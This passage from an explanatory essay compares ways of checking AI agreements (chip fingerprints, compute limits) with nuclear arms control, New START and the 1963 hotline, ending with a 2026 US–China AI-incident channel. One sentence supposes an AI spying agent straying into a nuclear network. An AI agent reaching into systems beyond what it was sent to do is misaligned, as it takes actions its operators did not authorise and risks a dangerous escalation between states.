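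A treaty limiting the training of very large models would be easier to check than a promise about how an army uses AI. Large data centres use so much power that satellites can find many of them, and inspectors could keep a register of advanced chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce training records that matched the fingerprints. If 1% of the chips had secretly taken part in a banned project, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95% of the time.

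This wouldn't work for chips that inspectors didn't know about. The limit would also have to keep falling, because researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount required was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needed 80,000 chips would need only 10,000 two years later.

Inspecting finished models is much harder. A state can copy one onto a few disks and run it on a small number of machines, and the same model may both write emails and propose targets. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that countries keep the ways they are putting AI into their armed forces well hidden. A ban on using AI for cryptanalysis would be almost impossible to check, since a project as cheap as the attack on HAWK would leave nothing visible by satellite. The ban would also stop researchers from using AI to find weak ciphers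 before an enemy does.

### Hotlines and nuclear treaties

Nuclear arms control was easier because negotiators could define what they were counting. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors could make up to 18 visits a year, and on some of these they chose a missile and checked how many warheads it carried.

Even so, New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that Trump wants a new deal that includes China. According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, China wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first because each has more than 5,000 warheads.

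In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports.

| Arrangement | What each side must do | How the other side can check |
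| --- | --- | --- |
| Washington–Moscow hotline, 1963 | Answer messages | Send a test message |
| New START, 2011 to 2026 | Keep within limits on warheads and launchers | Inspections, data exchanges and satellites |
| US–China AI-incident channel, announced 2026 | Report incidents, still undefined | No public method |
| US–China understanding on military AI, 2026 | Involve humans in major decisions | No public method |

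The incident channel is more realistic because it has more in common with a hotline than with New START. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officials in Washington needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments set up the hotline the following year. In 1971 they also agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. They could do this without revealing how many weapons they had or trusting each other much.

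A similar rule for AI would help if a spying agent strayed into a nuclear network, though its owner would have to admit to spying and the other side might not believe the explanation. In Shenzhen, Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for all three powers, according to Kang, so China now at least accepts the general idea.

The other side may not answer a call. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. Regular meetings like those in Washington and Shanghai may help, because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer.
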